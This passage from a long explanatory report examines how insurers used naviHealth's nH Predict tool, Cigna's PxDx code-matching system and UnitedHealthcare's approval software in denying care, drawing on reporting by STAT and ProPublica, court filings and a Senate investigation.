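The ten patients also show why passing is not enough, because their stays differ from the estimate by 7.2 days on average. Suppose ten new patients need the same numbers of days, and the plan stops paying for all of them after day 17. Four of them lose a total of 36 days of care they needed. The other six gain nothing, because they would have left by then anyway. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, told Ross and Herman that when a plan relies on an average, "the people who are the neediest are going to suffer." A better report would give a range, such as 8 to 28 days, which covers eight of the ten stays.

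Errors can also cancel out between groups. If estimates are five days too short for poorer patients and five days too long for an equal number of richer ones, the average error across both groups is zero. A tester would have to compare projected and actual stays separately by income, race, diagnosis and living situation, and check most carefully the estimates for patients with unusual combinations of illnesses, who have few close matches.

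The tool should also predict more accurately than the facility's therapists. The therapists could write down their own estimates before seeing the tool's, and the tester could compare the two sets of errors. Where the estimates differed by a week or more, independent clinicians could follow the patients and judge when each one stopped needing daily skilled care. If nH Predict did better, UnitedHealth would have a good argument for using it in planning, but not for treating its average as a deadline.

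### Past stays and present needs

All of these tests need a correct answer to compare with the estimate, and the length of a past stay is a doubtful one. The model's label, meaning the outcome it learns to predict, is the number of days a patient stayed, while Medicare's rules depend on the number of days she needed. "Length of stay is not some biological variable," Ziad Obermeyer told Ross and Herman. It also depends on what the patient can afford, whether she has family to help, and how accessible her home is.

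The recorded length of a stay also depends on the insurer. If a plan stopped paying on day 17 and the patient went home, her record shows a stay of 17 days even if she needed 30. A model trained on many such records would learn to predict short stays. In the invented example, cutting off all ten patients at day 17 leaves five stays of 17 days and five shorter ones, with an average of 13.4 days. A model trained only on those new records would project 13.4 days for the next ten patients. If the plan cut them off at that point and updated the model again, the projection would fall to about 11.5 days, although the patients' needs had not changed.

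The cutoffs would also make the model look more accurate. In the first round, the average gap between projected and recorded stays falls from 7.2 days to 3.6, because no recorded stay runs past its projection. naviHealth's 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected days would have a similar effect. A low error in the company's records could therefore mean either that the tool predicts recovery well or that staff are good at enforcing its predictions.

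This feedback is a risk, but nobody has shown that it happened. It would be weaker if naviHealth rarely updated the model or included many older records. Patients who win appeals also weaken it by adding longer stays to the data. naviHealth says it has data on outcomes, so it could reduce the problem by matching new patients only with people who recovered well and did not return to hospital. The bias could also run the other way, because any stays that facilities extended to collect the daily payment would push the estimates up. To find out which way the estimates are biased, an auditor would need to know who paid for each stay in the database, whether it ended with a denial and what happened to the patient afterwards.

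## What naviHealth's employees and internal documents revealed

Nobody has published an audit of that kind. But naviHealth's staff could see what happened when a clinician thought a patient needed care for longer than nH Predict projected. Managers' responses in those cases can help us tell whether the projection was used as an honest forecast or as a savings target.

Most of the public evidence comes from four articles that Ross and Herman published in STAT between March and December 2023. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for the series reprints them in full.

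### Who spoke and what the reporters saw

| Article | People from inside naviHealth | Internal material |
|---|---|---|
| March | The founder, Tom Scully, who had sold his stake | Confidential company documents and records of patients' cases |
| July | Five former employees, all anonymous | Staff messages |
| November | Three former care coordinators, of whom only Amber Lynch gave her name | Performance goals, a staff presentation, training documents and messages |
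| December | One current and one former employee, both anonymous | Rules for staff who screen admission requests |

Not counting Scully, between six and eleven employees contributed to the articles, including a coordinator whom the reporters watched at work. The number is uncertain because some people may have spoken for more than one article. Most stayed anonymous because they feared legal action or harm to their careers.

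The employees' accounts may not be representative, because people who are content with their employer seldom contact a reporter. The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* page traces the December article to tips from employees who thought a practice was unethical. The internal documents are less subject to this bias because managers wrote them for staff, not the press. However, the articles quote only short extracts from them, so readers can't check the context.

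### How managers discouraged longer stays

According to Ross and Herman, naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the algorithm projected. In one training document, the company told them to mention the tentative discharge date on their first visit, so that a later denial would not surprise the patient, and to raise it again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. Coordinators had to log these conversations, and managers audited the logs.

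Giving a family early warning of discharge is sensible, and Patrick Conway, the Optum executive who oversaw naviHealth, argued on a company podcast that most people would rather be at home. UnitedHealth maintains that coordinators set review dates by their own clinical judgment, but the former employees described much less freedom. To get a patient more time, they had to stop a discharge process that was already under way.

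Nursing homes often objected to the discharge date, and another training document listed responses for coordinators. If a nurse argued that a patient with a feeding tube should stay, the coordinator was to reply that the tube had to provide 26 percent of daily calories to count as skilled care under Medicare's rules. If the nurse said more generally that it was unsafe for the patient to leave, the coordinator was to point to nH Predict's comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A naviHealth spokesperson told the reporters that the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

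The feeding tube answer cites a coverage rule that a nurse can check against the patient's chart. The other answer starts from the average and leaves the nurse to prove that her patient is an exception, although many patients in any group need longer than the average.

Former employees said that managers also questioned coordinators who tried to extend a stay past the projected date or approve a more expensive facility. If a coordinator did it repeatedly, managers asked whether she needed retraining. Managers wanted explanations for appeals too, since an appeal typically added several days to a stay. Lynch said her supervisor told her that her patients appealed too often and asked whether she was finding out why. naviHealth replied that it asks patients about their appeals to fix unresolved problems and does not try to intimidate them.

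In the former employees' accounts, managers asked only about stays that ran long, although the reporters may not have asked whether managers also questioned early departures. A company interested mainly in accuracy would want to know about errors in both directions, so this pattern fits a savings target better than honest forecasting.

### The 1 percent target

In 2022 naviHealth set coordinators a target of keeping nursing home stays within 3 percent of the days that nH Predict projected. For 2023 it lowered the figure to less than 1 percent. One coordinator's written goals for that year included a variance of "<1% overall". A presentation for a larger group of staff included the same target and the group's monthly results. The group met the target early in the year and went slightly over it in the summer.

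naviHealth does not dispute that the target existed. Its spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the figure used company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. If a coordinator missed it, supervisors would look into the reasons, but they would not apply it to an individual patient's care.

The harm such a target could do depends on whether it applies to a group of patients or to each patient separately. Suppose ten similar patients need 8, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 20, 25 and 31 days of skilled care, a mean of 16, and nH Predict projects 16 days for each. If the plan stops paying for everyone after day 16, seven patients lose nothing. The other three lose 4, 9 and 15 days, 28 in all.

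A 1 percent target for the whole group would not require any of those cuts. The projections add up to 160 days, so the group may use 161.6, and the patients need exactly 160 in total. The patient who needs 31 days can have them because others leave earlier than projected.

The documents describe a target for patients as a group. According to Ross and Herman, naviHealth calculated the variance across patients, so ten patients projected to stay a total of 100 days could stay a total of 101. None of the documents they quote makes this target a deadline for each patient. But former coordinators described working under something close to an individual deadline, and the instructions about the timing of reviews also suggest one. One former coordinator said that after Optum took over, nH Predict became "a tool that you'd better make it happen or there's consequences". The written target is well established,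 but the evidence that managers enforced it patient by patient comes mainly from employees' accounts.

Even a group target can force cuts if the projections are too low. If nH Predict had projected 14 days for each of the ten patients, the group's limit would have been 141.4 days. The coordinator could then have met the target only by cutting 18.6 days that patients needed.

Chance also matters more when a coordinator has fewer patients. The coordinator the reporters watched had 27 patients on the list, and during one recent week there had been 40. If the needs of 27 patients varied as much as those of the ten in the example, and the projections were right on average, the coordinator would miss the target by chance more than 40 percent of the time. Across all of naviHealth's patients, these differences would average out, and the company would almost never miss it. A target that is harmless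 for the whole company can therefore put pressure on individual coordinators who have done nothing wrong. By the time a coordinator sees that she is over the target, the patients who recovered quickly have gone home, and she can only shorten the stays of those recovering more slowly.

The change from 3 percent to 1 percent may also be less severe than it sounds. The 2023 document counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, and the 2022 document did not mention them. If the example included an eleventh patient, who was projected to stay 16 days but went back to hospital after 3, the whole group could use 177.8 days. That would leave almost 175 days for the original ten, or 9 percent more than they need. If naviHealth left short stays out in 2022, the new target could have been easier to meet than the old one. The coordinator would also have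 gained 13 unused days because a patient got worse.

### Amber Lynch's dismissal

Lynch, an occupational therapist in Georgia, told Ross and Herman that naviHealth fired her in the spring of 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on the number of patients she had to see. The company had first put her on a performance plan and given her chances to improve. Her case supports the claim that missing the target could count against an employee, but it doesn't show that she would have kept her job if she had met it.

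Lynch said the target made no allowance for a patient who caught pneumonia or Covid during a stay. She remembered a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery who still could not climb the stairs in his home when his projected date arrived. A manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. The director of rehabilitation replied that this was unsafe and that her staff would not teach it. Lynch thought Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay for him, so the denial may have been lawful even if the request was demeaning.

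UnitedHealth told the reporters that it considers many factors when it assesses clinicians and that no single measure determines a denial. In a 2026 court filing, UnitedHealth Group said that coordinators' performance measures are irrelevant to the patients' lawsuit because only medical reviewers can deny care.

But coordinators decide which cases reach a medical reviewer. According to Allysia Druga's sworn account, a coordinator refers a case when she can't determine that the care is necessary. A coordinator worried about meeting her target may refer a borderline patient she would otherwise have approved, and the physician can then deny the care without knowing about the target. Lynch and the other former coordinators said instead that they had to request extensions and that most requests failed. The procedure may have changed after they left, or managers may have allowed them less discretion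 than the official rules did.

### Patients on intravenous antibiotics

In 2021, naviHealth employees in at least two states noticed that medical reviewers were ending payment for seriously ill patients whom staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave. The employees complained to one another in messages that Ross and Herman read. Two of the patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics when the algorithm projected that they could go home. Medicare classes intravenous treatment as skilled care, and one employee called the cases "pretty clear cut-and-dried". Another had raised a patient's case twice, but the reviewer still refused.

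Staff also complained that one physician kept rejecting their recommendations. A supervisor answered that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". She or he told staff to keep documenting their cases as well as they could, and said some poor decisions were inevitable with so many complicated files.

A senior clinical manager later told the reporters that naviHealth had not known of the complaints about the antibiotics or the reviewer. The manager said the company trains its physicians to read every document in a case and apply Medicare's rules. But a supervisor had answered one of the complaints in writing, so at least one person in management knew, though more senior managers may not have.

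Antibiotics make a good test case because the doctor has prescribed a set number of days, so nobody has to predict the patient's need from an average. The remaining question is where the patient should receive them, because Medicare pays for a nursing facility only if, as a practical matter, the patient can't get the skilled care elsewhere. A nurse might visit some patients at home, or a relative might learn to give the drug. In one case the reporters examined, the family was not comfortable giving it, which made discharge harder to justify. Casey Schwarz, a lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center, cautioned that nobody could say whether the denials broke the law without all the details, but said her organisation had helped patients win similar appeals.

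This episode weakens the insurers' assurance that a physician makes every denial. A coordinator who had followed the patient recommended more care, but a physician who may not have read her notes overruled her. The messages do not give the physician's reasons. The physician may have been rushed, or may have shown automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's answer. The articles do not show that naviHealth rewarded its medical reviewers for denials, and UnitedHealth Group has agreed to produce documents showing that their pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or refuse.

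### Staff who found the tool useful

Several of the former employees who criticised naviHealth blamed how it used nH Predict rather than the tool itself. One former coordinator interviewed by Ross and Herman supported the tool because it was meant to get patients home sooner, where they usually want to be and are less likely to get an infection. The coordinator also said that the company "definitely wanted you to be conscious of the predicted discharge date", and that everyone involved wanted to make money.

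These witnesses did not condemn everything, which makes them more persuasive. They dated the change to UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth in May 2020, after which Optum hired many more clinicians and standardised their training. The former staff said the new standards often favoured the cheapest kind of care and the projected discharge date, though a growing company has good reasons to want similar patients treated alike. A former medical reviewer said the job became "basically not using your clinical judgment" and had been very different before Optum.

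Their dating can't be the whole explanation, because Frances Walter's denial came before the purchase.

### Rules that did not need an algorithm

The December article was about admissions, and the documents it drew on show that naviHealth restricted its clinicians without using any prediction. The documents listed requests for nursing facility care that frontline staff, mostly nurses and therapists, had to send to a medical reviewer instead of approving themselves. The list covered most people who already lived permanently in a nursing home, people whose dementia limited what they could gain from therapy, people with wounds, and people moving from a long-term care hospital.

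Ross and Herman's two sources said the physicians usually denied these requests. A permanent resident who broke her hip and asked for daily therapy after surgery would probably be refused, they said, while a woman with the same injury who lived in an apartment would probably be approved. naviHealth later added exceptions, such as for residents with a new feeding tube or on intravenous antibiotics, but the sources said these helped only a small minority.

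naviHealth answered that it sent these cases to physicians because they were complex, and it denied trying to block residents' access to care. It rejected the claim that its physicians almost always refused them, but it also said that it did not know its own denial rates. The two employees did not know the rates either, so neither side had figures to support its description.

On 8 November 2023, managers told frontline staff that they no longer had to work within "very strict parameters" and could use more discretion. The company said it made the change because an internal review found that frontline staff could approve more of the cases, and it denied that it was responding to federal scrutiny. The current employee said managers then asked staff to record every approval for a nursing home resident in a spreadsheet. The spokesperson was unaware of any such instruction.

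Extra review by a physician can protect patients if the physician is as willing to approve care as to deny it. Frontline clinicians at naviHealth never had the power to deny care, so the company's rule only took away their power to approve it. People wrote that rule, and it would have stayed in place if naviHealth had switched off nH Predict. If many of the resulting denials were wrong, the company and its reviewers were at fault. The documents don't include the patients' records, so they can't establish that the denials were wrong.

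### What staff could and could not see

A patient whose coverage ended got a notice and, often, a vague reason. Her naviHealth coordinator also knew the projected discharge date, whether anyone at the company had recommended more care, how the medical reviewer responded, and what the manager asked afterwards. The coordinator could also compare dozens of cases and notice when the instructions changed.

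But staff told Ross and Herman that they did not always learn how patients fared after discharge, so they could not say how often an early discharge did lasting harm. They could also mistake one difficult manager's demands for company policy. In early 2026 naviHealth employed about 2,300 clinicians, including some 1,500 coordinators who review continuing stays and 122 medical reviewers, according to UnitedHealth Group. The reporters had fewer than one source for every 200 of these clinicians. We can infer little from the silence of the others, since many of them would have risked their jobs by speaking.

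Michelle Freed, whose mother was in a California nursing home, told the reporters that a naviHealth coordinator had told her, "You have to stay in your lane or else." Freed took this to mean that her mother's care had to follow a fixed timeline. Her account is secondhand, but it matches what the former coordinators described.

In the patients' lawsuit, *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey et al., 2026) repeats the allegation that naviHealth disciplines or dismisses employees who depart from nH Predict's recommendations. This adds less corroboration than it might seem to, because the suit grew out of the articles (STAT, 2026) and the allegation may rest on the same few people.

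Better evidence may come from the company's files. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce records of how naviHealth has evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and medical reviewers since November 2017. The judge made no finding about whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage, and let UnitedHealth withhold the tool's data and source code (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The patients' lawyers may therefore learn more about the pressure on staff than about the accuracy of the tool's projections. The public may see little of either, because some papers are already under seal, according to a *Joint Motion to Continue Sealing* (2026).

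The records start before UnitedHealth's plans began using naviHealth in July 2019, so they could show whether discipline became stricter afterwards. They could also show whether coordinators who exceeded the projected days were disciplined more often than colleagues who were just as late with their paperwork, which would help settle what Lynch's case leaves open. But Julie Karger, a UnitedHealth personnel director, swore that the files generally record a dismissal with a short code, such as one for "involuntary", and no explanation. The only written record of why someone lost her job may be her managers' own notes, which are not part of those files.

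## Cigna's automatic matching of claims to diagnoses

naviHealth's former coordinators described arguments with their managers over individual patients. Former doctors at Cigna, another of the largest US insurers, described denials that nobody argued about, because no doctor had opened the patient's file. In March 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published their accounts in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The article is about PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which Cigna applies to bills for tests and treatments that patients have already had. The patients whose cases are public had coverage through an employer, so Medicare Advantage's rules and appeal routes did not apply to them.

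### A list instead of a forecast

A doctor's bill has one code for the procedure and others for the patient's diagnosis. For certain procedures, Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses it accepts. If the codes match the list, the software approves payment. If they don't, it marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical reviewer, whom Cigna calls a medical director. The reviewer can reject a whole batch of claims with one electronic signature.

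In a hypothetical case, the list might accept a vitamin D test for osteoporosis but not for bone pain. Every claim that pairs the test with bone pain would then fail. Anyone with Cigna's list could predict what PxDx would do with any claim, whereas an outsider can't predict nH Predict's estimate. PxDx doesn't learn from data, so its mistakes come from a bad list or from codes that omit something important about the patient.

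Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a blood test is how a doctor would find one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided he had needed it, and Cigna paid. The second refusal cited his medical records, so someone had presumably looked at them by then, but the Cigna doctor's review did not correct the mistake.

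Automatic checks on billing codes are common. Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, use software to stop payment on wrongly coded claims, but ProPublica reports that this software does not reject claims on medical grounds. PxDx does reject claims on medical grounds, which many states allow only after a company doctor has reviewed the claim.

### Why the cheap signature mattered

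Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who later became Cigna's chief medical officer, helped design PxDx after Cigna recruited him in 2010 to find savings. He told ProPublica that his team had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare. Normally a nurse screened a doubtful claim and a doctor reviewed it. This could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so Cigna spent less by paying for a cheap test than by reviewing the claim.

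Under the earlier formula, a denial is worth more to a plan when it costs less to handle. Because the patient has already had the test, the plan doesn't pay for a cheaper substitute, so it saves the price of the test multiplied by the chance that the denial stands, minus the handling cost. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If all of them won, refusing a $350 test would save an average of $332.50 before handling. The plan would keep $32.50 of that if handling cost $300, and nearly all of it if a bulk signature cost almost nothing.

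In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for one nerve test without review. In a company presentation that year, officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna would have lost money on these denials if each had cost a few hundred dollars to process, so signing them in bulk made them worth issuing.

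The presentation also warned of "a negative customer experience" and higher costs for patients. Cigna added the test to the list anyway. Officials expected patients to dislike the change and pay more, but that doesn't mean the 17,800 refusals would be wrong. Cigna planned to keep paying for the test for some conditions, and the other patients may not have needed it. Muney defended the list by saying that it targeted care Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful, and that everyone gains when such care isn't paid for.

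It is also unclear who kept the money. Cigna insures some plans and only administers others, and ProPublica's figures do not separate them. Where an employer pays the claims, the employer would benefit first from a denial.

### What 1.2 seconds means

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 claims would take 100 hours in total across all the doctors. ProPublica took the number of denials and the average time from company documents but did not explain how Cigna measured the time. The average may include only the time a doctor had a batch on the screen, which would leave out any time spent studying the coverage policy beforehand.

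The 1.2 seconds per claim is an average, so doctors did not necessarily look at each claim for that long. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..." which is a fifth of a second per claim. A doctor who spent a minute on one claim in a batch of 50 and ignored the other 49 would average 1.2 seconds.

The number of denials provides a check on review times that does not depend on Cigna's own timing. An internal spreadsheet listed how many PxDx cases each reviewer had handled, and former Cigna doctors said the figures were denials. The last column below is calculated as if each reviewer did nothing else for 40 eight-hour working days.

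| Reviewer | Denials in two months | Total time at 1.2 seconds each | Most time possible per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest | 121,000 | 40 hours | 9.5 seconds |
| Second named | More than 80,000 | 27 hours | 14 seconds |
| Third named | More than 63,000 | 21 hours | 18 seconds |

Even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong, the busiest reviewer could not have averaged ten seconds per claim without working overtime. Nobody can read a medical file that fast. If all 50 claims in a batch had the same procedure and diagnosis, a doctor could sensibly check them with one decision, but that decision would be about Cigna's rule and would miss anything unusual about a particular patient.

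Properly reviewing 300,000 claims, at five minutes each, would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. Muney said in the system's defence that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors and would add to the cost of medicine.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that it created the system to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings". That may be true of tests that staff used to review by hand, but it can't be true of the nerve test, because Cigna was already paying for it without review and the list could only add refusals. Nobody outside the company knows how many claims PxDx approves, so outsiders can't calculate a denial rate from the 300,000 denials.

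The company also said that PxDx "does not result in any denials of care", because the patient has already had the treatment. That does distinguish it from naviHealth, where a denial could send someone home from a nursing facility. A PxDx denial usually leaves the patient with a bill for a few hundred dollars, and sometimes the patient may not owe even that. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out the positions of Cigna and the patients suing it, Cigna argued that most of its contracts stop in-network doctors from billing patients for the balance. Still, a surprise bill might lead a patient to skip the next test.

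In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) described PxDx as a process for "high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments" and denied that it is an "algorithm". The description of the tests fits what former employees told ProPublica. The claim that PxDx is not an algorithm is harder to accept, because a fixed procedure for checking codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. If Cigna means that PxDx is not artificial intelligence, the public evidence supports it, but a simple list can replace a doctor's judgment as easily as a sophisticated model can.

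The sharpest disagreement is about what the doctors did. In the joint report, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other. It said medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked basic facts such as the patient's race and gender. Muney said PxDx denials were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

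Cigna's own lawyers rely on Muney, which makes it awkward for the company to contradict him. In its motion to dismiss the lawsuit, Cigna (2024) cited his explanation in the ProPublica article that PxDx let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. The motion did not mention his remark about doctors and nurses. Both statements could be accurate, since Cigna may have had the right to refuse most of these claims and still have refused them without the review it had promised.

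### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023, four months after ProPublica's article. Their lawyers amended the complaint three times, and the final version had six plaintiffs. That version took its figures of 300,000 denials and 1.2 seconds from ProPublica, so it does not independently confirm them.

In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and that none existed for these three. Cigna said that Kisting-Leung's plan did not cover her ultrasound scans and that it had closed another woman's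 claim because medical records never arrived. The plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary. Patients and their lawyers can easily be wrong when they suspect that software denied a claim.

The remaining plaintiffs were Samantha Dababneh, who had a vitamin D test; Randall Rentsch, who had injections for a pinched nerve; and Abdulhussein Abbas, who had back surgery. Cigna later admitted using PxDx on some of Abbas's claims and, for Rentsch, only on claims for laboratory drug tests. Judge Dale Drozd ruled on three legal claims in March 2025.

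| Claim | Who could continue | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid benefits, under federal law | Nobody | The plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that covered their treatment |
| Breach of fiduciary duty, under federal law | Dababneh, Rentsch and Abbas | The plans allegedly promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary |
| Unfair competition, under California law | Dababneh and Abbas | State law lets only a physician or other qualified health professional refuse care as unnecessary |

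Rentsch had waited too long to bring the California claim. According to the complaint, one of his denial letters, from 2016, mentioned PxDx. The letter also weakens the accusation that Cigna kept the system secret, although few patients would have known what the name meant.

A fiduciary must act in the interests of the people it serves, and Cigna agreed that the law made it one. The fiduciary claim depended on the plaintiffs' allegation that Cigna's policies promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director". Cigna replied that it had kept the promise because, by the plaintiffs' own account, doctors used PxDx to deny the claims. Drozd wrote that Cigna was reading the plan to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language. He reached that view even assuming that the law gave Cigna wide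 discretion to interpret its plans.

The judge ruled on what the promise means. The ruling doesn't establish that Cigna broke it, because at this stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true. Courthouse News made the same point in its report. Cigna could still win if the evidence shows that doctors did consider each claim.

The surviving claims also concern how Cigna made its decisions, not whether it should have paid, so Dababneh could win without proving that she needed her vitamin D test. The judge confirmed that the plaintiffs could seek an order changing how Cigna handles claims, but did not decide whether they could also recover money under the fiduciary claim. The plaintiffs chose not to rewrite their claim for unpaid benefits, though he had allowed them to.

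By August 2026 only Dababneh and Rentsch remained as plaintiffs, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses, whose testimony will also be used in a similar suit in Connecticut. The two sides asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to seek permission to represent everyone whose claims PxDx denied. The trial date was 30 November 2027.

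How much the case matters may depend on that request. The plaintiffs argue that Cigna applied one practice to everybody. Cigna answers that each test has its own coverage policy, that some patients appealed and others didn't, and that the reasons for a denial differ "from claim to claim". Those differences would matter a great deal if the court had to decide who needed which test, but they matter less to whether a doctor reviewed the claims at all. Cigna's emphasis on them also seems a little inconsistent with a process that let its doctors reject 50 claims at once.

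### Reviewers under pressure and reviewers with nothing to do

Potter groups the Cigna case with the suits against UnitedHealth and Humana as fights over algorithmic denials, but the accusations differ. Former naviHealth staff say managers pressed them to follow a forecast, so the clinicians must have been forming their own opinions. Cigna is accused of having doctors review claims in name only, without seeing the patient's file, so it would have had no need to press them. Cigna did send its reviewers a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases, but ProPublica did not report that the company punished anyone for being slow.

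Bad prediction, one of the four explanations for wrongful denials, doesn't apply here because PxDx makes no predictions. Habitual deference also fits poorly, because a doctor who defers to a number has at least seen the number and the patient's notes, while these doctors reportedly saw no notes or anything else they could weigh against the software. The remaining explanations are that Cigna wanted savings and that it was correcting overuse, and they could both be true. Independent clinicians could estimate how often the denials were wrong by reading the charts behind a random sample of them.

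The most useful number in Cigna's internal files would be how many claims the reviewers removed from a batch and approved for payment. ProPublica's spreadsheet has only the number of denials they signed. If reviewers almost never removed a claim, either nearly all the claims on the list belonged there or the signature was a formality. Checking a sample of patient charts would help determine which.

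## What the Senate found in insurers' own documents

The reporters who wrote about naviHealth and Cigna had to rely on insiders, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations questioned insurers directly. In May 2023, two months after the first articles appeared, it began asking UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna, how they handled prior authorization in Medicare Advantage. The three companies covered nearly 60 percent of the programme's members. Staff for the subcommittee's chairman, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents and published their findings in October 2024.

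The Senate also obtained figures that Medicare did not collect. Insurers had to report how many requests they denied in total, but not how many of each kind. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent, while its denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7 to 22.7 percent. A regulator looking at the totals could not have noticed the increase for post-acute care.

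### Denial rates from 2019 to 2022

The table gives the share of requests to enter each kind of facility that the insurer initially refused, before any appeal.

| Insurer and facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Requests in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% | 272,687 |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% | 46,395 |
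| UnitedHealthcare, long-term care hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% | 8,393 |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% | 65,897 |
| Humana, inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% | 32,752 |
| Humana, long-term care hospital | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% | 8,882 |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% | 189,762 |
| CVS, inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 39,468 |
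| CVS, long-term care hospital | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% | 6,618 |

These are admission denials only. The figures leave out coverage terminations, so they can't show whether nH Predict's projections shortened anyone's stay.

UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 percent of requests across the three kinds of facility in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The staff put the increase from 2019 to 2022 at 172 percent, but the rates they reported give an increase of 161 percent. UnitedHealthcare refused about 74,500 requests in 2022, compared with about 28,600 if it had kept its 2019 rate for each kind of facility.

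Even so, UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate, which had started much lower, ended the period slightly below those of the other two insurers. With the facilities combined in the same way, Humana refused about 25 percent of requests in 2022 and CVS about 26 percent. The Senate staff had no review of patients' charts that could show whether UnitedHealthcare was correcting overuse or refusing care that patients needed.

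Senate investigators linked the rise in nursing facility denials to naviHealth because UnitedHealthcare announced in March 2021 that it was moving its Medicare Advantage post-acute care there. The denial rate for nursing facilities in 2022, naviHealth's first full year managing that care, was nine times the rate in 2019. But the rate had already tripled by 2020. naviHealth could have caused part of that early rise, since some of UnitedHealth's plans were already using it.

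Humana was also a naviHealth client, yet in 2022 it denied nursing facility requests half as often as UnitedHealthcare did. Hiring naviHealth evidently doesn't produce a high denial rate by itself, and what each insurer asked it to do may matter more.

The pandemic also makes the trend harder to interpret. From March 2020 to May 2023, Medicare relaxed some admission requirements, including the three-day hospital stay before entering a nursing facility. Looser rules should have led to more approvals, which makes UnitedHealthcare's rising denials more striking. But crowded hospitals may have requested places for patients they would normally have kept or sent home, giving insurers more requests to refuse. The staff found no sign that Medicare Advantage members had become healthier, but they couldn't compare the patients for whom care was requested.

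### UnitedHealthcare's approval software

Minutes from early 2021 suggest how software that can only approve requests could still increase denials.

In March of that year, a company committee saw a presentation on the "HCE Auto Authorization Model", named after the healthcare economics department. The model sorted requested procedures into those it could approve at once and those it would "force pend", or set aside for staff. It weighed how often UnitedHealthcare already refused the service, how prone the service was to fraud or waste, and how much staff time an automatic approval would save.

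The minutes of the April meeting recorded that tests had produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning that clinicians who used the model denied more requests. The minutes attributed the increase to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". In a footnote, the staff added that the minutes don't show the model taking decisions away from clinicians.

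If the minutes are right, at least some of the extra denials corrected earlier mistakes. But a careful search of a patient's records should sometimes find overlooked reasons to approve care too, and the passages the staff quoted mention only reasons to refuse it. Independent clinicians would have to read the files on which the first and second reviews disagreed to check the company's explanation.

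The model could also have raised denials by choosing which cases people reviewed. Suppose an insurer's staff review 200 of 1,000 requests and refuse 30 percent, or 60. If new software sends them 300 requests and they refuse the same share, denials rise to 90, even though a person still makes every refusal. At its May meeting, the committee worried about the cost of "increasing manual review rates" in the division that ran Medicare Advantage. It tentatively approved the model and planned to consider later whether to send more kinds of request to staff.

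A second tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, pointed reviewers to the relevant parts of a patient's records and saved six to ten minutes per request in tests. When committee members asked whether it might bias reviewers, they were told that the doctor or nurse was responsible for checking the evidence. That doesn't answer the question, because a reviewer can check everything the software highlights and still miss relevant evidence it left out.

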